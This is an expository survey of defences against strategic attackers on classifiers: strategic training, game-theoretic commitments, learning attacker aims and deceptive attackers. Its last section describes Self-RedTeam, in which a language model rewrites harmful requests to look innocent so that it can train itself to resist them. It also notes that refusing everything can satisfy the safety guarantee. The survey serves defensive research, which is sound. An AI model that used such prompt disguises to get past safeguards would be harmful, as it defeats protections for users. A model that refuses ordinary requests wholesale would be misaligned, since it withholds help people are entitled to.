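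Other sets have no such member. Consider attackers who have exactly one target label for each correct label, such as "dog" for cats and "truck" for cars. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, there are $9^{10}$ of these attackers, or about 3.5 billion. An attack on a cat depends only on the row for cats, so the developer can find the worst target in each row separately instead of trying every attacker. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of classes. The strictly opposed attacker's table dominates all of these tables, but training against it would be too cautious, because that attacker can choose a different target for each picture, while these attackers must use the same target for every cat.

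To train a network, Ehrenberg and colleagues alternate between attacking pictures and updating the parameters, as in adversarial training. Let $T$ be the set of labels that the attacker finds useful for a given picture. The search looks for

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{y'\in T}\; \hat p(y'\mid x+\delta)$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the network gives to a label. The usual attack instead lowers the probability of the correct label. Alternating training can miss good commitments when the attacker isn't trying to raise the defender's loss, but that risk is smaller here, because every label in $T$ is a mistake and so the attacker never succeeds without hurting the defender.

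### Attackers with one target per class

The first experiments used the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which uses the common ResNet18 design. It classified an average of 69.9% of pictures correctly against attackers with one target per class, compared with 45.5% under the general attack, in which the attacker gains from any mistake. Accuracy against single-target attackers ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, and the strongest of them reduced accuracy more than some attackers with three targets per class.

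Ehrenberg and colleagues then tested what a defender gains by knowing the attacker's exact utility. They sorted single-target attackers into ten groups by how much each attacker damaged the adversarially trained network, drew 15 from each group, and trained networks against them. Strategic training beat adversarial training in every group, by an average of at least 6 percentage points against the stronger attackers and up to 10 against the weaker ones.

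The difference depended heavily on how similar the target was to the correct label. CIFAR-10 contains four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal, and it is easier to make a network mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck. The strategically trained network tended to be less accurate when the attacker wanted to turn more classes into others of the same type (correlation $-0.84$). Ehrenberg and colleagues propose that adversarial training puts effort into preventing easy mistakes the attacker doesn't want, which leaves the network more exposed to the harder ones it does want.

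### When the defender knows only the type of mistake

Few defenders know an attacker's exact target for every class. More realistically, a defender might know only whether the attacker wants mistakes within a type, such as one animal for another, or between types, such as an animal for a vehicle. Ehrenberg and colleagues call these attackers semantic and anti-semantic. For each kind, one payoff table dominates all the others, so strategic training takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

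They tested both cases on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of road-sign photographs that they divided by type of sign. They used three network designs: VGG, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT). Each cell of the next table gives the percentage of images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly, followed by the percentage for the strategically trained one.

| Pictures and network | Attacker | Untouched | Under the expected attack | Under the general attack | "Deflected" |
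|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Within type | 67.7 / 72.2 | 46.4 / 50.9 | 39.3 / 33.7 | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Within type | 79.8 / 78.9 | 49.6 / 52.5 | 45.5 / 40.7 | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Within type | 53.1 / 58.1 | 39.8 / 44.0 | 33.3 / 23.6 | 11.1% |
| GTSRB, VGG | Within type | 80.5 / 82.4 | 47.2 / 58.3 | 43.8 / 47.0 | 23.2% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | Within type | 90.9 / 92.0 | 55.4 / 64.9 | 53.9 / 61.7 | 23.2% |
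| GTSRB, ViT | Within type | 79.4 / 80.2 | 49.6 / 49.9 | 47.1 / 42.4 | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Between types | 67.7 / 80.3 | 56.8 / 69.8 | 39.3 / 25.0 | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Between types | 79.8 / 85.1 | 67.4 / 73.4 | 45.5 / 33.4 | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Between types | 53.1 / 65.3 | 45.8 / 58.7 | 33.3 / 13.1 | 40.7% |
| GTSRB, VGG | Between types | 80.5 / 88.2 | 63.2 / 71.2 | 43.8 / 36.7 | 25.3% |
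| GTSRB, ResNet18 | Between types | 90.9 / 92.0 | 73.0 / 79.1 | 53.9 / 49.0 | 26.0% |
| GTSRB, ViT | Between types | 79.4 / 83.5 | 64.6 / 74.0 | 47.1 / 34.0 | 36.1% |

Strategic training did better under the expected attack in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 13 points. It also did better on unaltered pictures in eleven of them.

The last column gives what Ehrenberg and colleagues call the share of attacks deflected. They divide the gain under the expected attack by the gap between an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered images and the adversarially trained network's accuracy under that attack. For VGG on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who wants mistakes between types, this is $(69.8-56.8)/(89.2-56.8)$, or 40.1%.

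"Deflected" is a misleading name, because much of the gain doesn't come from stopping attacks. In the same example, the attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10.9 points, from 67.7% to 56.8%, and the strategically trained network's by 10.5 points, from 80.3% to 69.8%. Of the 13-point gain, 12.6 points came from the strategically trained network's higher accuracy before the attack. The other two networks show a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when the attacker wants mistakes between types. This supports the claim that adversarial training is overcautious, and the defender benefits whether the gain comes from higher initial accuracy or from resisting attacks. On road signs, more of the gain usually came from resisting attacks. For ResNet18 with an attacker who wants mistakes within a type, the attack lowered accuracy by 35.5 points for the adversarially trained network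 and 27.1 points for the strategically trained one.

Averages can also hide large losses in a single class. Ehrenberg and colleagues report accuracy by class for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who wants the network to confuse classes of the same type. Strategic training raised accuracy on attacked frogs from about 56% to 79% but lowered it on attacked cats from about 17% to 5%. An attacker who submitted only cats would do better against the strategically trained network, even though the defender had predicted the attacker's aims correctly.

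Strategic training can also be worthwhile when attacks are too rare to justify adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet18 classifies 93.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none when the attacker wants mistakes between types. By Samsinger and colleagues' rule, adversarial training is then worthwhile only if attackers control more than about 16% of the inputs, compared with about 10% for strategic training.

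### When the defender is wrong about the attacker

On CIFAR-10, every strategically trained network was less accurate under the general attack than the adversarially trained one. The gap was largest for the vision transformer trained to expect mistakes between types, which had an accuracy of 13.1%, compared with 33.3% after adversarial training. A later version of the paper describes strategic training as giving a reasonable degree of protection against the general attack. That description is fair for the networks trained to expect mistakes within a type, but hard to accept for this vision transformer.

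A defender can use the table to work out how sure they need to be of the attacker's aim before choosing strategic training. Suppose attackers alter every picture and the choice is between the two ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10. Strategic training gains 6.0 points over worst-case training if the attacker wants mistakes between types, but loses 12.1 if the attacker will take any mistake. It therefore has the higher expected accuracy only if the defender is at least 67% sure that the attacker wants mistakes between types, since $12.1/(6.0+12.1) = 0.67$. Across the six comparisons on CIFAR-10, this threshold ranges from 52% to 70%. It would be higher for a defender who cares more about avoiding a disaster than about average accuracy.

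Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest a way to hedge. For each batch of pictures, the defender trains with probability $1-h$ against the utility it expects the attacker to have, and with probability $h$ against a randomly chosen alternative. In tests with single-target attackers, when the expected utility was right, strategic training beat adversarial training for every attacker they considered. The advantage shrank as $h$ rose, but some of it remained at $h = 0.8$ even for the strongest attacker.

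To see what happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker's utility, they tested the same networks against the worst of all the single-target attackers. Strategic training did worse than adversarial training at every value of $h$. A higher $h$ narrowed the gap but never closed it, even at $h = 1$, when the defender trains against all the alternatives equally. Strategic training is meant to give good average performance, whereas this test measures performance in the worst case.

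Smaller errors about the attacker did less harm. In one test, the real attacker differed from the expected one but came from a set of attackers with the same general aim. When the expected attacker was weak, strategic training soon caught up with adversarial training as $h$ rose, and did slightly better at about $h = 0.7$. So strategic training may still help a defender who correctly identifies only whether the attacker wants mistakes within or between types.

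### Was the general attack strong enough?

Some of the results for ordinary networks show that the general attack was not a true worst case. On road signs, an ordinary VGG network classified 15.4% of pictures correctly under the general attack, but only 5.8% when the attacker wanted mistakes within a type. An attacker who gains from any mistake could make that same attack, so the network's true worst-case accuracy is at most 5.8%. VGG shows the same reversal on CIFAR-10, although the figures there are below 1%.

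The likely cause is the difference between the two searches. Robey and colleagues showed that lowering the probability of the correct label can leave the network's answer unchanged. The strategic attack instead aims at a particular wrong label.

Another reason for caution about the road-sign results is that VGG and ResNet18, when trained against an attacker who wanted mistakes within a type, also beat their adversarially trained counterparts under the general attack. The strategically trained ResNet18 scored 61.7%, and the adversarially trained one scored 53.9%. Adversarial training is supposed to minimise error under the general attack, so it should have won. Either the general attack missed mistakes that the strategically trained network would make, or it was too weak during training to produce a good adversarially trained network.

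Some of the advantage of strategic training on road signs may therefore come from a better search during training rather than from knowledge of the attacker's aims. A developer could separate the two effects by running the strategic search with every wrong label in $T$. This would give a strictly opposed attacker that uses the same method, much like Robey and colleagues' BETA. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to trust because adversarial training did win under the general attack. But adversarial training's 45.5% is well below the 70.7% that the best public defence had reached by 2023, and better networks and data could increase or reduce the benefit of modelling incentives.

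### Keeping the attacker uncertain

Most of the evidence for strategic training still comes from this one set of experiments, which Ehrenberg and colleagues first published in June 2024 and last revised in June 2025. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a related question in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, where the defender announces several possible classifiers and privately chooses which one to use. They assume that people are cautious and change their features only if doing so would get them a favourable decision from every announced classifier.

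In the earlier bank example, applicants can raise their scores by up to 2 points, and those with true scores of at least 5 would repay. Suppose the bank announces that its threshold is somewhere from 5 to 7 and privately uses 5. Applicants below 5 can't be sure of reaching the threshold, so they don't try, and the bank rejects them. Everyone else gets a loan, so the bank makes no mistakes, but applicants between 5 and 7 raise their scores unnecessarily. The bank could have been just as accurate by announcing a threshold of 7. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove more generally that uncertainty about a threshold alone has only a limited effect.

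Uncertainty about how the classifier weighs different features can help more. A firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not say which. Candidates who are good at only one may find it too much work to prepare for both. In some cases, the resulting accuracy is higher than the best linear classifier could achieve if nobody changed their features. The approach depends on people being cautious and unable to find out which classifier is in use, so it suits an annual exam better than an online filter that attackers can test repeatedly.

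### Using the defender's own costs

A defender can also focus on more harmful mistakes without guessing what the attacker wants. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trains networks with a table in which each entry is the harm to the defender when an attack makes the network mistake one class for another. In medicine, for example, mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one is usually much worse than the reverse.

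Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, show how to obtain a guarantee for such a table. In randomised smoothing, the network classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives the most common answer. Let $p_y$ be the share of copies that receive the correct label, and $p_k$ the share that receive wrong label $k$. If the correct label is the most common, no change shorter than

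$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{k} p_k\big)\Big]$$

can alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The standard guarantee takes the maximum over all wrong labels, and Xin and colleagues take it only over the harmful ones. They prove that the resulting distance is never shorter than the standard one.

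Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and the network gives the correct label to 70% of the noisy copies, a harmless wrong label to 25% and a harmful one to 5%. The standard guarantee covers changes of length up to 0.30. The guarantee against the harmful mistake extends to 0.54, but a change between 0.30 and 0.54 might still produce the harmless mistake. The developer has to estimate the percentages from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Strategic training offers no such guarantee, because its search for attacks can miss some.

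A table of the defender's costs and a table of the attacker's incentives can look alike, but they carry different risks. For example, grading a medium item as low is a cost to the marketplace, but the seller gains nothing from it. If the defender fills in the table only with its own losses, being wrong about the attacker's aims doesn't weaken the guarantee. But Xin and colleagues also interpret a zero in the table to mean that attackers have no significant incentive to cause that mistake. A defender who enters zeros for this reason is relying on a guess about the attacker, as in strategic training.

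## What can a defender do who does not know the attacker's aims?

Information about the attacker's aims helps only if it is accurate. In the two-classifier game, where a successful B is worth 1 to the attacker and a successful C is worth $w$, a small mistake can double the loss. A defender who moves first and believes that $w = 1/2$ runs $F_B$ with probability $p = 2/3$ and expects to lose $1/3$. If $w$ is really 0.51, attack C is worth 0.34 to the attacker and B only 0.33, so the attacker uses C and the defender loses $2/3$. The worst-case strategy, $p = 1/2$, would have kept the loss at $1/2$.

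A mistake in the other direction does less harm. If $w$ is really 0.4, the attacker uses B as expected and the defender still loses $1/3$, although a better-informed defender could have reduced the loss to 0.29.

### Leaving a margin for error

The defender can protect itself by running $F_B$ a little less often. At $p = 0.6$, B is worth 0.4 to the attacker and C is worth $0.6w$, so the attacker prefers B for every $w$ below $2/3$, and the loss stays at 0.4. To protect against every $w$ up to a bound $W$, the defender sets $p = 1/(1+W)$, or just under it to avoid a tie, and loses $W/(1+W)$.

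| Largest $w$ covered ($W$) | Probability of $F_B$ ($p$) | Loss if $w$ is within the bound | Loss if $w$ is above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row is the worst-case strategy. In every row the two losses add up to 1, so a defender who is more than 50% sure of the bound does better on average by relying on it than by using the worst-case strategy. But this weakens the guarantee, since a defender who wrongly trusts a bound of $1/4$ loses 0.8.

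The jump in the loss also occurs in other games. Bulinski and colleagues showed that optimal randomised commitments nearly always depend on a favourable tie, and they also estimate the size of the jump. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from a wide range. The chance that the best commitment is randomised and the jump is no bigger than $\Delta$ is at most proportional to $\Delta$ divided by the width of the range, so negligible jumps are rare.

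Another way to leave a margin is to assume that the attacker may use any attack whose utility is within $\delta$ of the best, and will pick the most harmful of these. Game theorists call the solution a robust Stackelberg equilibrium. With $w = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the attacker's utility from B must exceed its utility from C by at least 0.1, which means $1-p \ge p/2 + 0.1$, or $p \le 0.6$. The largest allowed value, $p = 0.6$, is the same commitment that covered every $w$ up to $2/3$.

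Korzhyk and colleagues note that models of imperfect attackers also guard against errors in the defender's estimate of the attacker's utility. The reason takes one line. Let $\hat G$ be the estimate and $G$ the true utility, and suppose they never differ by more than $\eta$. If $\hat q$ is the attacker's true best response and $q'$ is any other attack, then

$$\hat G(p,\hat q) \;\ge\; G(p,\hat q)-\eta \;\ge\; G(p,q')-\eta \;\ge\; \hat G(p,q')-2\eta$$

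An allowance of $\delta = 2\eta$ is therefore always enough, but it can be far too cautious. If $w$ is $2/3$ instead of $1/2$, then $\eta = 1/6$ and the rule gives an allowance of $1/3$, although 0.1 was enough. In this game, any allowance above $1/4$ returns the defender to the worst-case strategy.

The attacker may also misjudge $p$ because it has seen only a limited sample of the defender's behaviour. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) treats this as a robust optimisation problem and notes that finding the best commitment is NP-hard. According to earlier work it cites, the ordinary Stackelberg commitment is already close to the best in zero-sum games.

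### Assigning probabilities to different attackers

A bound on $w$ ignores how likely each value is. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the attacker has one of several types, and each type $\theta$ has its own complete set of payoffs. The defender knows the probability $\mu_\theta$ of each type but not which one it will face. It commits to one strategy, each type responds with the attack $q_\theta(p)$ that suits it best, and the defender minimises the average loss:

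$$\min_p \;\sum_\theta \mu_\theta\, L\big(p,\,q_\theta(p)\big)$$

Suppose $w$ can be $1/4$, $1/2$ or 1 in the two-classifier game. The best commitment is always at a point where some attacker type is about to switch attacks, so there are three candidates. The last two columns give the average loss for two sets of probabilities.

| $p$ | Types that use B | 60%, 30% and 10% | 80%, 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
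| 4/5 | $w = 1/4$ | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 2/3 | $w = 1/4$ and $1/2$ | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the second set of probabilities, the defender does best by ignoring the two rarer types, whose attacks then succeed 80% of the time. A low average doesn't protect the defender if those probabilities are wrong.

Larger games are hard to solve because the defender must choose one commitment for all attacker types. Linear programming can find the best commitment that produces a given combination of responses, but ten types choosing among ten attacks have $10^{10}$ possible combinations. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard and that no fast method can guarantee a good approximation unless P = NP. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) proves that the difficulty persists in security games even when each type makes only one attack. Small cases are still manageable, since the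 first model for Los Angeles airport was a Bayesian game of that kind.

### Adversarial risk analysis

When neither player sees the other's choice, Bayesian game theory also assumes that both players start from the same probabilities and that each knows the other does. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) calls this assumption unrealistic. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, drops it by solving the problem for only one player. That player uses its own probabilities for whatever it doesn't know about its opponent. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) explains that the method doesn't look for an equilibrium, which makes complex problems easier to handle.

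Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, apply it to the kind of problem that a spam filter faces. In outline, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Assign probabilities to the attacker's possible preferences and beliefs.
2. Draw one set of preferences and beliefs, and work out the best attack for an attacker who has them.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of draws that lead to each attack is the defender's forecast.
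4. Choose the defence with the lowest expected loss under the forecast.

In the two-classifier game, suppose the attacker can't observe $p$ and has to guess it. The defender considers all guesses from 0.4 to 0.7 equally likely, and also considers $w$ equally likely to be $1/4$, $1/2$ or 1. An attacker uses B if its guess is below $1/(1+w)$. This happens 100% of the time when $w = 1/4$, 89% when $w = 1/2$ and 33% when $w = 1$, so the defender predicts that the attacker will use B 74% of the time. The best defence is to always run $F_B$, with an expected loss of 26%.

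This defence is deterministic because the forecast doesn't depend on $p$. If the forecast is wrong and the attacker uses C, the defender loses every time. If the attacker can observe $p$, the defender has to make a separate forecast for each $p$, as in the Bayesian Stackelberg game. Researchers have used adversarial risk analysis for problems such as piracy, counter-terrorism and cyber-security, where neither side is likely to know what the other believes.

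### Learning from observed attacks

A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can learn its aims from its choices. If $w$ is between 0 and 1, the attacker switches from B to C at some $p$ between $1/2$ and 1. The defender can start by trying the midpoint, $p = 3/4$. If the attacker uses B, the switch is above $3/4$, and if it uses C, the switch is below. Trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time halves that range, so ten attacks locate the switch to within 0.0005.

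Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) and Balcan, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2015) developed learning methods for larger games. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these and similar methods as needing only a polynomial number of rounds. But *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of choices the leader (here, the defender) has, even against one type of follower. So these methods are fast only when the defender has few options to mix.

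When the attacker's type changes from round to round, the defender's success is usually measured by regret, which here is how far the defender's total payoff over $T$ rounds falls short of what the best fixed commitment would have earned. The 2015 work lets an adversary choose the sequence of types, but assumes that the defender knows every type's payoffs. Bollini and colleagues object that in a security game the defender would then have to know which targets every possible attacker prefers. They remove the assumption and find that the result depends on what the defender sees after each attack.

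If the defender sees only the attack, learning can be extremely slow. Suppose two attacker types are equally common, and both choose a harmless attack when $p$ is between 0.700 and 0.701. Below this range, the first type uses attack X and the second uses Y. Above it, they swap. Outside the range, the defender always sees X and Y equally often, so it can't tell whether to raise or lower $p$ and has to try about a thousand values. The range can be as narrow as the precision of the payoffs allows. Bollini and colleagues prove that if each payoff takes up to $L$ bits to write down, then for any learning method there is a game in which the regret after about $2^{2L}$ rounds is of order $2^{2L}$. With 32-bit payoffs, this is about $2^{64}$.

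If the defender also learns the type after each attack, it knows which side of the window it is on. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that works in stages. Each stage estimates how common the types are, sets aside those too rare to matter yet, maps how the others respond, and discards commitments that are clearly not the best. Each new stage halves the margin of error. Regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The operator of a public classifier may not get this feedback, though, because it often won't know who made an attack or why.

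### Can attacks on a classifier reveal the attacker's utility?

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. They gave simulated attackers one, two or three useful wrong labels for each correct label, then tried to infer the attackers' utility tables from their attacks. In one method, they took the network's wrong answer to be the label the attacker wanted. In the other, they compared the attacker's change to the picture with the changes their own attack would make for each possible target, and chose the target whose change was closest. The percentages below are for one, two and three useful labels.

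| Network attacked | Evidence used | Attacks with target correctly identified | Entries of the utility table recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wrong answers | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Ordinary | Changes to the picture | 98.9 / 99.4 / 99.3 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Adversarially trained | Wrong answers | 54.2 / 71.4 / 85.8 | 90.0 / 85.0 / 76.7 |
| Adversarially trained | Changes to the picture | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

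The robust network's wrong answers are a poor guide to the attacker's aims because many attacks fail and produce a mistake the attacker didn't want. When more labels are useful to an attacker, it is more likely to reach one of them, so the method identifies more targets correctly. But the method recovers less of the table, because attackers mostly reach the easy labels and leave little evidence of their interest in the hard ones.

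The perfect scores in the last row are probably optimistic. To measure the change, the defender needs the original picture, which a marketplace that receives a doctored photograph doesn't have. The defender also has to guess how the attacker searches for changes, and must know how many labels the attacker finds useful to fill in the table.

A correct inference about the attacker's aims can go out of date, because the attacker may turn to mistakes that the defender has stopped guarding against. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested such attackers on VGG networks. When the attacker wanted any label of another type, a network trained to resist mistakes within a type classified 48.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 56.8% for an adversarially trained network. When the attacker wanted another label of the same type and the network had been trained to resist mistakes across types, the figures were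 23.8% and 46.4%. An ordinary network got almost no pictures right, so strategic training gave some protection, but in the second case only about half as much as adversarial training.

### Attackers who hide their aims

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can pretend to have different aims. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses the same amount if either target falls, but one is worth three times as much to the attacker. With the payoffs rescaled, this is the two-classifier game with $w = 1/3$.

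If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to use $p = 3/4$, and B succeeds a quarter of the time. If the attacker instead behaves as if $w = 1$, using C whenever $p$ is above $1/2$, the defender settles on $p = 1/2$. The attacker then goes back to B, which now succeeds half the time, so its utility and the defender's loss both double. An attacker who valued B and C equally would also be willing to use B at $p = 1/2$, so the defender cannot detect the deception from the attacker's behaviour.

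Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in security games where the defender can guard any target separately, one of the attacker's best lies always leads the defender to a worst-case strategy. If that strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, then every best lie has this effect, and pretending to be strictly opposed to the defender is one of them. The defender could have worked out the same strategy from its own losses without observing any attacks. The result does not count losses during the learning period and assumes that the attacker keeps pretending afterwards.

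Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extend the analysis to all finite Stackelberg games. Suppose the attacker wants the defender to commit to $p$, so that it can respond with $q$. It can answer every other commitment with the most harmful attack available. The defender will then accept $p$ if the loss there is no more than it could guarantee with its worst-case strategy. So the attacker can bring about exactly those outcomes with

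$$L(p,q) \;\le\; v$$

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a deceptive attacker can always keep its responses consistent with a fixed set of preferences, so the defender can't count on inconsistencies to reveal the lie. For every outcome that satisfies the inequality, some false set of payoffs leads to it, and the attacker can compute those payoffs quickly. Deception can therefore take away everything the defender gained by moving first, but it can't push the loss above $v$ while the attacker keeps acting on the false payoffs. If the attacker later stops, the only limit is the largest loss possible with the strategy that the defender has learned.

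### Making the lie unprofitable

The defender can respond by committing in advance to a policy that specifies what it will do for each set of aims it might infer. In the last example, the defender could announce that it will use $p = 0.51$ against anyone who behaves as if $w = 1$. To keep pretending that $w = 1$, the attacker would then have to use C, which gives it only $0.51/3 = 0.17$, less than the 0.25 it would get by behaving honestly. The policy raises the defender's loss to an attacker who really does have $w = 1$ only from 0.50 to 0.51.

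Preventing other lies can add more to the defender's loss. The same attacker could pretend that $w = 1/2$, and the defender would then use $p = 2/3$ and B would succeed a third of the time. To make this lie unprofitable by the same method, the defender has to set $p$ slightly above $2/3$, so that anyone who behaves as if $w = 1/2$ must use C. But its loss to attackers who really have $w = 1/2$ then rises from $1/3$ to $2/3$. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common those attackers are.

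Gan, Xu and colleagues study this trade-off in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), for a defender who knows the probabilities of the types. In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and changes in black-market prices produce two equally common types of poacher. One type gains more from the first area than from the second, and the other values them equally. If the loss is 1 minus the ranger's payoff, the average loss would be 0.75 if both types were honest, but it rises to 1 if the first type imitates the second. The best policy slightly changes the patrols against the second type so that it goes to the second area. The first type would have to go there too to imitate it, so it no longer gains by lying. The average loss is then 0.7525, whereas a single Bayesian commitment for both types would give a loss of 1.

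In another of their games, a defender who ignores deception gets an arbitrarily small fraction of the payoff that a good policy would secure. But finding the best policy is hard when the attacker could be one of many types. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee much more than $1/K$ of the best possible payoff, where $K$ is the number of types. The problem is manageable if there are only a few types, or if the defender may randomise among its responses to each type and considers only policies under which nobody gains by lying.

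When the defender doesn't even have a list of possible attacker types, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest that it deliberately respond imperfectly to what it learns, like the people in economists' models who make mistakes. In randomly generated games, their policies led to much smaller losses for the defender than ignoring manipulation did.

Deception sometimes helps the player it deceives. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma by Gan, Xu and colleagues, the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, which makes the leader confident enough to cooperate, and both do better. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) finds a similar effect when the follower has a limited budget for distorting what the leader observes. In one case, the distortion partly corrects a bias in the leader's estimates and reduces the leader's regret. The players' interests overlap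 in these games, and a defender can't count on that.

### Is learning still worthwhile?

Economists have long known of a case in which learning about a strategic opponent is useless. A seller meets the same patient buyer repeatedly and doesn't know how much the buyer would pay. If the seller cuts the price after a refusal, a buyer who would have paid the full price has a reason to refuse. No pricing plan beats charging the best single price every time. Albert and colleagues call this the No Learning Theorem.

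They argue that pricing is an exception. In repeated games with randomly drawn payoffs, they prove that the probability that the leader can benefit from learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows, even if the follower plans ahead and cares about the future as much as the leader does. This doesn't contradict the work on deception, because their leader commits at the start to a plan for all rounds that allows for the follower's attempts to mislead it, while the defender in the earlier examples trusted what it saw. Computing the best plan is NP-hard, but a simpler plan that learns during the first few rounds and then exploits what it learned did nearly as well in simulations.

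Real attackers and defenders don't have randomly drawn payoffs, so their games could resemble pricing more than the typical random game. The benefit is also an average over types whose probabilities the leader knows. Albert and colleagues contrast their result with work by Balseiro and colleagues on leaders who want the best worst-case result over a set of possible distributions. Under the conditions of that work, a fixed plan is optimal and the leader gains nothing by learning.

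## What does a zero-sum game guarantee for a language model?

So far, the attacker has mostly made small changes to a picture, and the defender has chosen from a few labels. When the defender is a language model, the attacker can write any prompt and the defender any answer. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of a change has no obvious counterpart here, because a harmful request stays harmful however much an attacker rewords it. A prompt usually has no single correct answer either, so developers use a reward model, a separate model that scores a prompt and its answer together. If the defender tries to raise this score and the attacker tries to lower it, the game is zero-sum.

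*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a training method based on a zero-sum game. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt.

### How Self-RedTeam works

One language model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Each round starts from a seed prompt, which is either an undisguised harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it. For example, one seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and another asks for a program that reads public ones. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to look innocent, or a harmless seed to look suspicious, and the defender answers. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win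 by refusing everything. In both roles, the model reasons in private before it writes.

A judge model, WildGuard, then decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns $h$ for a harmless answer and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also earns $f$ for refusing a harmful prompt or for not refusing a harmless one, and otherwise loses $f$. Stated as losses, these rewards come to:

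| | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | $h+f$ | $f-h$ | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless prompt | $h-f$ | $-h-f$ | $f-h$ |

The attacker's utility is the same number, so this part of the game is zero-sum, but two other terms are not. Each role gains something for following the required format. The attacker also gains if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same category as the seed, and loses the same amount otherwise.

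Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw seeds from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful. Give half of each kind to the attacker to rewrite, and send the rest to the defender unchanged.
2. Have the current model write the attacks and the answers.
3. Get the judge's labels and calculate each role's reward.
4. Compare each reward with the average for the same role, and update the model so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

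The separate averages in step 4 matter because the same parameters have to learn from opposite rewards. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 training steps, which took two to four hours on four GPUs. In their main version, they also trained the model on 30,000 of its own original answers to preserve its conversational ability.

### A safe answer to every prompt

The theorem is about a simpler game with no terms for format or faithfulness to the seed. Liu and colleagues assume that the defender scores $-1$ for a harmful answer, 0 for a refusal and 0 or more for any other safe answer. The defender's loss is the negative of this score.

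Let $(\hat p,\hat q)$ be a Nash equilibrium, let $L(\hat p,x)$ be the defender's expected loss if the attacker always sends prompt $x$, and let $p_0$ be a defender that refuses everything. Then for every prompt $x$,

$$L(\hat p,x)\;\le\;L(\hat p,\hat q)\;\le\;L(p_0,\hat q)\;=\;0$$

If the first inequality were false, a strictly opposed attacker would gain by sending $x$ every time. If the second were false, the defender would gain by refusing everything. So both hold, and no prompt has an expected loss above 0. If the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, that answer can't be harmful, because a harmful answer has a loss of 1.

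This guarantee doesn't ensure that the model is useful, because a model that refuses everything gives the developer a guarantee at least as strong. Refusing everything can even be an equilibrium. Suppose that for at least one prompt, such as a request for weapon instructions, refusing is at least as good as any other response. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses every prompt, neither can do better by changing strategy.

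Language models also usually draw their answers at random, and the theorem then limits only the average loss on each prompt. Suppose the attacker always asks for weapon instructions and the defender always refuses. On a cooking question, the defender gives a helpful answer 60% of the time, with a loss of $-0.8$, and a harmful answer 40% of the time, with a loss of $1$. Its expected loss is $0.4 - 0.6\times 0.8 = -0.08$, so this is still an equilibrium.

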